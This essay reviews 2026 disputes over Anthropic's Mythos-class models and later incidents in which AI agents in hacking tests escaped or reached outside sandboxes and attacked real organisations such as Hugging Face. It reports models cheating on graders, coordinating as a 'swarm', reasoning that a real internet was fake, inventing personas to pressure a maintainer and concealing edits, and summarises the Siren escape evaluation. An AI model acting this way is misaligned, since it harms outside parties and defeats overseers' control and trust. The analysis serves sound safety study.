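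Anthropic started a public ledger of flaws in May but didn't update it for about three months. After the update, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counted 2,736 listed flaws out of 26,153 that Anthropic said it had found (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). Only 202 were marked as fixed, while Anthropic's dashboard showed 421. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%.

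Garrity also doubted Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of the flaws it had checked were real, because the company had withdrawn more entries than maintainers had fixed. This point is weaker than his others, because the 245 withdrawn entries were about 9% of the ledger, roughly what you would expect if the claim were true. But more than 2,000 other entries were still unfixed, and maintainers may yet reject many of them. Garrity's company sells competing information about software flaws, though he acknowledged that AI tools are very useful for finding them.

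Anthropic also quoted selectively. In May, it repeated praise from the security company XBOW for the model's "absolutely unprecedented precision". Eight days earlier, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) had reported that XBOW also found the model weaker at confirming that exploits worked, and that it sometimes overstated the importance of its findings. Leaving out these weaknesses is ordinary marketing and doesn't make the results false, but it is a good reason to read company updates alongside other sources.

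### On general sale two months later

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, to the public. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus took this as proof that the April warning had been a sales routine of "scare, hype, release". He compared it to how OpenAI handled GPT-2 in 2019 and pointed out that some of the people involved, including Dario Amodei, now run Anthropic. He also noted that Anthropic's valuation had jumped after the April launch.

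Anthropic answered that it had added safeguards. Its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) described separate AI systems that watch for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that switches off all the safeguards, without finding one. Anthropic admitted that the AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test. Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 but without the hacking safeguards, went only to Glasswing members.

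Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) identifies the important difference between the public model and Mythos Preview in its headline. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview because of its hacking skill, and the public version was supposed to refuse to use that skill. Marcus mentioned that Anthropic had "tacked some guardrails on", but he treated them as a detail. If they worked, the danger described in April was still restricted. Anthropic had also announced in April that it wanted to sell such models once it had better safeguards, so the release was not a change of plan.

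The timing is harder to defend. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed the necessary safeguards and that, as far as it knew, no other AI company had either. A week later, it declared them ready. Anthropic may have been finishing its tests that week, but it gave no hint in the earlier statement that a release was so close. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, noted that just over a week before the launch, the company had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told her that the release was "very much due to" greater confidence in the safeguards.

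Marcus's pattern fits these events, but so does the plan Anthropic had announced. A careful company would also warn people, build protections and then release the product. The rise in valuation doesn't show which explanation is right, especially because Anthropic's annualized revenue had grown from $9 billion to $30 billion in the three months before the April launch.

### Can a confession be an advertisement?

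Anthropic's defenders point out that the card contains a lot that an advertiser would cut, such as the footnote limiting the escape claim, the leaks and shutdowns that early versions caused, and the admission that the company had underestimated them. The post *Against credulous AI hype* argues that people should read model releases as advertising. A commenter replied that companies don't usually advertise by confessing to mistakes outsiders would struggle to discover, like the technical error that exposed the model's private reasoning during training.

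The Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine calls warnings about one's own AI "business negging", after the practice of flirting by insult. A company that says its product is dangerously powerful is also saying that it is powerful. The technology journalist Mathew Ingram, who quoted Levine's term, thought in *Anthropic's new Mythos model* that Anthropic could be overdoing the publicity and still be right about the danger.

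Some of the admissions are much better advertisements than others. A model that breaks out of a sandbox might impress a company buying a hacking tool, but the company is unlikely to want one that shuts down colleagues' jobs or puts the company's code on a public website. In the email story, the escape makes the model look skilled, while the unrequested posting makes it look unsafe to use. The card also reports that the model failed to escape from a properly configured sandbox. Ottenheimer used this failure as evidence against Anthropic, though both it and the 4.4% figure he cited came from Anthropic.

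The footnote is weaker evidence of good faith. A company that wanted attention could put the exciting part in the main text and the qualification in a footnote, to quote if anyone complained. But Anthropic published the qualification on the same page and the same day, and a company trying to deceive its readers would have had little reason to do that.

The last defence is that withholding the model cost Anthropic money. Rob Wiblin argued in April that a general release would probably have pushed Anthropic's yearly revenue into the hundreds of billions of dollars. *Against credulous AI hype* objects that he didn't explain this estimate, and suggests that the model may not have been ready, with a share sale approaching. The user who started the forum thread *The Myth about Mythos* suspected Anthropic had to limit access because the model was so demanding to run.

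The user had no inside information, but some evidence supports the idea. The draft that leaked in March described the model as expensive to run and not ready for general release. Even in June, Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in its subscriptions for only two weeks, then charge extra until it had enough computing capacity. If capacity was already short in April, Anthropic gave up much less by holding the model back than Wiblin supposed, because it could not have served all those customers anyway.

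## Later breakouts that nobody had requested

Much of the April mockery depended on the fact that a simulated user had told Mythos Preview to escape. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute disclosed incidents in which nobody had told the model to escape. In each case, testers had asked a model other than Mythos Preview to hack something as an exercise, and the model went on to target real companies or people.

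### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

On 16 July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) revealed that the attack had come from its own models during an internal test. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

The test was ExploitGym, one of the hacking benchmarks on which Mythos Preview had done well. An agent has to exploit a piece of software to retrieve a hidden answer, called a flag. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse such work, to see the most they could do. The assignment called for hacking but did not include attacking another company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, describes the incident as evidence that agents can take dangerous actions "that no human directed".

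The models broke out of this sandbox, which nobody had left open by mistake. They had no direct internet access and could install software packages only through an internal service. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to get online. An early Mythos Preview had failed to do something similar for outside testers, although the flaw here was in a service connected to the sandbox rather than the sandbox itself.

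Once online, the models inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke in to get them. They ran code on dozens of its servers, took a limited amount of private data and got credentials for the company's messaging platform. Some agents also copied private test data into a public dataset, an unrequested posting similar to the one in the email story. At OpenAI, agents gained full administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI said none of this affected its customers' data.

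Most of this effort to cheat did nothing for the agents' scores. Most agents already had the correct flag, but they had read in the benchmark's public materials that the grader would also check how they found it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this. In many cases, the agents kept attacking Hugging Face for days after they had the answer.

OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but they left each other messages in the package service, divided up the work and sometimes called themselves a "swarm". One reasoned that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", then weighed that against the goal of finding a solution. Tasks that looked impossible seem to have driven much of this behavior. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages.

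In July, OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused" on the test. By late August it had concluded that their actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", and it called the incident a "warning shot". It found that an earlier training run had reinforced increasingly elaborate cheating, which may have made the research model more likely to try the same methods here.

### Anthropic searches its own records

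Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began looking for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, which Anthropic grouped into three incidents, a model broke into a real organisation's systems.

The review had missed some records, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident among them. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training records and many tests that had nothing to do with hacking. A first automatic pass flagged 9.2 million of these for Claude to review. Anthropic reported in September that this search had found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Nobody could read that many transcripts, so the result depends on how well Claude spots misbehaviour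 by other versions of Claude.

All four incidents happened in exercises built by an outside company, Irregular. As in OpenAI's test, the model had to break into a target and retrieve a flag. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but set no limits on where the model could look. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the models did have internet access. They ran without the filters against hacking that Anthropic puts on its released products.

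| Model | What it did | Harm Anthropic reported | When the target looked real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, in four separate runs | Took credentials and user data, and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package on a public site | 15 outside systems ran it, and the model used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database | Reasoned that it was still in a simulation |
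| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Unauthorised access | Eventually stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task | Unauthorised access | Anthropic had not yet investigated in depth |

Opus 4.6 broke into real systems in January 2026, without Anthropic knowing, about three months before anybody joked about the sandwich. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July hadn't noticed anything either.

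### How Anthropic changed its verdict

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools. The models were relying on a false statement about the internet, and Anthropic thought it was arguably reasonable for them to treat what they found as part of the exercise.

Anthropic withdrew much of this in September. It now blamed two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, where a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, where it keeps pursuing a task even when that could do harm. The company admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said they were.

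The most worrying case involved Mythos 5. The model needed an account to publish its package, the account required an email address, and getting an address seemed to require a phone number. It tried and failed to find money for a phone number, then eventually found an email provider that didn't require one. Early on it had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay", but it then decided that the internet it could see was probably fake.

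Anthropic tested that belief by showing the same evidence, one piece at a time, to fresh copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged that 79% of it probably came from real systems. During the incident itself, the model had clearly acknowledged such evidence in about 1% of its steps. Apparently the model could recognise the evidence, except when it had a plan that depended on ignoring it.

The researchers also replayed the session from different points with altered evidence. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to admit the possibility, but no less likely to continue. When told outright that it was connected to a live public machine, the model did not publish the package by its original route, but in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped it 90% of the time when it came immediately before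 the next step, but only 40% of the time when it came three steps earlier.

These replays are limited evidence because each one starts partway through a session in which the model had already gone wrong, and because Anthropic used AI graders to classify many of the results. The replays are still much better evidence about motive than anything Anthropic published on the email test.

Anthropic found no sign that the models in the incidents had goals beyond their tasks or tried to hide what they were doing. It considered the behaviour a more severe form of something it had already reported, and cited Mythos Preview's searches for credentials as an earlier example.

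### The AI Security Institute's tests

The British institute reported a separate case on 4 August. It had run a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, and AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that they occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs, or about one in five.

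In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer into accepting the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it concealed what it had done by editing its earlier activity to look harmless. Anthropic found no concealment in its own four cases. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

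The institute had deliberately switched on internet access so that the models could download tools, so nobody had broken or misconfigured a sandbox. It had not told the models to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the model to believe that no legitimate solution existed. But the institute saw the same behaviour in runs where the model had everything it needed, so the mistake can't be the whole explanation.

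### Siren: will it, rather than can it?

These incidents show that models will sometimes cross a boundary without being told to, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often. The tests differed, the mistakes were accidental, and the companies were looking for the worst cases. All the tests were also hacking exercises, so the instructions primed the model to attack from the start.

In November, Anthropic published an evaluation meant to fill this gap. O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, gave models routine jobs inside deliberately weakened sandboxes. Outside each sandbox they left something useful for the job, such as a file or a login credential. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox*, reports that every model faced the same set of more than 1,700 scenarios, across 26 kinds of sandbox.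 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* on the Chinese news site DoNews, explains that a second, properly secured sandbox surrounded the weak one to protect real systems.

The instructions never asked or allowed the model to leave the sandbox, and it could do its job, or report that it couldn't, without leaving. If it left, it chose that method itself, so Siren measures a model's propensity to break out. The escape in April could not measure this because the model had been asked to escape.

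Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of the scenarios. That includes fairly innocent cases, so Anthropic separately counted "misaligned use", where a model used what it found in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allowed:

| Model | Misaligned use |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 25.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 12.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models | 0.6% to 1.6% |

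The six models in the comparison did not include Mythos Preview, so the results are not direct evidence about the model in the email story. But Mythos 5 behaved badly in ordinary software work too, which suggests that its trouble that summer was not just a quirk of hacking exercises.

The temptation in Siren is artificial, since real sandboxes don't usually have a useful credential placed just outside a gap. Anthropic warned against reading the percentages as real-world rates. The models also ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's products. Scores can reflect skill as well as propensity, because a less skilled model might score well only because it never notices the gap.

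The wording of the task had a large effect, which gives the critics of the April test some support. According to Faisal, some of the instructions gave the model broad authority over its machine or told it to search thoroughly. Removing such text cut the rate of reaching outside by 23 to 26 percentage points in five of the six models. Removing deadlines and warnings about failure cut it by six points at most. A model can therefore reach outside without being told to, but is far more likely to do so when given vague permission.

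The models also reached outside the sandbox 68% to 96% less often when Anthropic described it and listed its rules, including an instruction to stop and report when something was missing. That is encouraging for people who run these models carefully, but it means the rate depends heavily on their writing down rules they might have thought too obvious to mention.

Anthropic built the test, chose the bait, decided what counted as misaligned and then reported that its newest models did best. It has not fully established why they improved. Training them to respect boundaries may have helped, but a model could learn to behave well in situations like Siren without behaving equally well elsewhere. An outside group could check this by running its own hidden scenarios. Anthropic did publish the figure of a fifth to a third, which suggests it wasn't only looking for flattering numbers.

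### Was this publicity too?

The suspicion that such stories were publicity soon returned. Platformer quoted replies expressing it in a column on "AI denialism", and it also appeared in a thread on a FreeBSD forum.

OpenAI's July announcement gave the sceptics some support. It called the attack "unprecedented", stressed "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", and encouraged security professionals to apply for access to OpenAI's models. Matt Levine's phrase "business negging" could fairly describe the announcement.

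But Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems before OpenAI did. It detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it without having been told that OpenAI's models were responsible. The email story had no such independent disclosure. The AI Security Institute, which reported an embarrassing case of its own, does not sell models.

Anthropic's incidents would also make a poor advertisement for its models' hacking skill, since the models got in through things like weak passwords. The developer and blogger Willison (2026) thought the incidents were becoming "something of a pattern", but found Anthropic's "less impressive" than OpenAI's. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that the companies have "multibillion-dollar incentives" to stop models behaving like this, and still can't. That is a good answer to the claim that the companies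 want the behaviour, though they could still use it as publicity afterwards.

Anthropic's July post arguably presented the company in a favourable light. It contrasted Anthropic's incidents with OpenAI's and pointed out that Anthropic's most recent model had stopped once it identified its target as real, though it warned against drawing firm conclusions from three cases. In September, the company reported that the model may have stopped by luck. When researchers replayed the session from various points, the model carried on attacking in most of the replays.

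Outsiders had more to check than in April. METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research published their own investigation of the OpenAI incident. Anthropic released the Mythos 5 transcript and agreed to give METR wide access to its records and staff. But Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, reported growing calls for disclosure three days after the first announcement. When OpenAI's full report came out in August, Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, still pointed out what it had omitted.

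### "Rogue" and "escape"

People also argued about the vocabulary. *Fortune* published an objection to words such as "rogue" and "escape", though one of its news reports referred to "the rogue AI incident". PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) referred to OpenAI's "rogue models". Waseem Ahmed, an engineer quoted by IT Brief UK, objected to describing the British case as "AI went rogue", because the agent hadn't turned evil or left its sandbox. It had a hard problem to solve and deceived people while working on it.

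"Escape" is accurate for OpenAI's models, which defeated a restriction that was working as intended. It is misleading for Anthropic's four incidents, where the way out was already open, and wrong for the British incident, as the institute pointed out. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) shows that a headline can be alarming without the word "escape".

"Rogue" fits all of these cases if it only means that a model did serious things its operators had not authorised, but none of the investigations found that a model had turned against its makers to pursue a purpose of its own. Most readers probably hear the stronger meaning, so it is better to avoid the word. Ahmed's correction shouldn't reassure anyone very much, though, because a maintainer dealing with several people invented by a model is no better off if the model was only trying to finish an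 exercise.

### Whose failure was it?

The sceptics' best point is that people made these incidents possible. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos called the Hugging Face attack "more of a containment story than an attacker story", and his *When AI doesn't know the target is real* draws the same lesson from Anthropic's disclosure. On this view, ordinary security practice still determines what happens, and frightening talk about AI distracts from somebody's failure to check a network connection.

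There is plenty of evidence of human failure. Anthropic and Irregular misunderstood each other about internet access, and neither checked. The British institute admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider open access as models improved. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI team had seen agents leaving messages and getting online in late May. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, and OpenAI rebuilt the affected service and restarted the hacking tests. The leaders handling the outage didn't know what the agents had been doing with the service. Anthropic agreed that its own incidents would not have happened if the test machines had been properly cut off from the internet.

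A misconfiguration explains how a model could reach a stranger's computer, but not why it attacked one. Whoever left the test environment open is to blame for the model getting out. They would still want to know why the model, after noticing signs that it had reached real systems, decided that these were part of the test and went ahead with the attack.

The differences between models support this answer. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 situation as a simulation and ran several models through it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, against roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The set-up was the same for all of them, so something about the models made the difference. (The newer ones always stated first that the environment was simulated, which was true, so even 30% is hard to interpret.)

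The argument from human error also fits OpenAI's case less well, because the models had to discover a flaw in the sandbox that nobody knew about. OpenAI could still have designed the sandbox more cautiously, and it should have acted on the warnings. People will keep making mistakes when they set up sandboxes, so it matters a lot how a model behaves when a sandbox is flawed.

### What this does to the April criticisms

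The later breakouts most weaken the claim that an escape during a test is harmless because the test is controlled. The AI Commons had described the email escape as part of an experiment designed to allow it. By September, models under test had entered the systems of several organisations that had no part in any experiment and hadn't agreed to one. A researcher running such a test might not know about the escape while it was happening.

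The argument that obedience isn't rebellion still holds, but it is much less comforting than it was. All the models in these incidents were still trying to complete a task somebody had given them, or had started out that way. Verma and Tkeshelashvili's April warning about obedient models that treat rules as obstacles describes what happened at Hugging Face fairly well.

The writers who left out the instruction in the April test were still wrong. What OpenAI's models did in July also doesn't show that Anthropic counted software flaws fairly in April, or that it should be the one to decide who gets a powerful hacking tool.

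There is now a stronger basis for the complaint that outsiders have to take a developer's word for what its model was doing. In July, Anthropic said publicly that its models had mostly made an understandable mistake. It had the transcripts at the time but read them too generously. Readers who had only Anthropic's summary couldn't have known that until the company corrected itself six weeks later.
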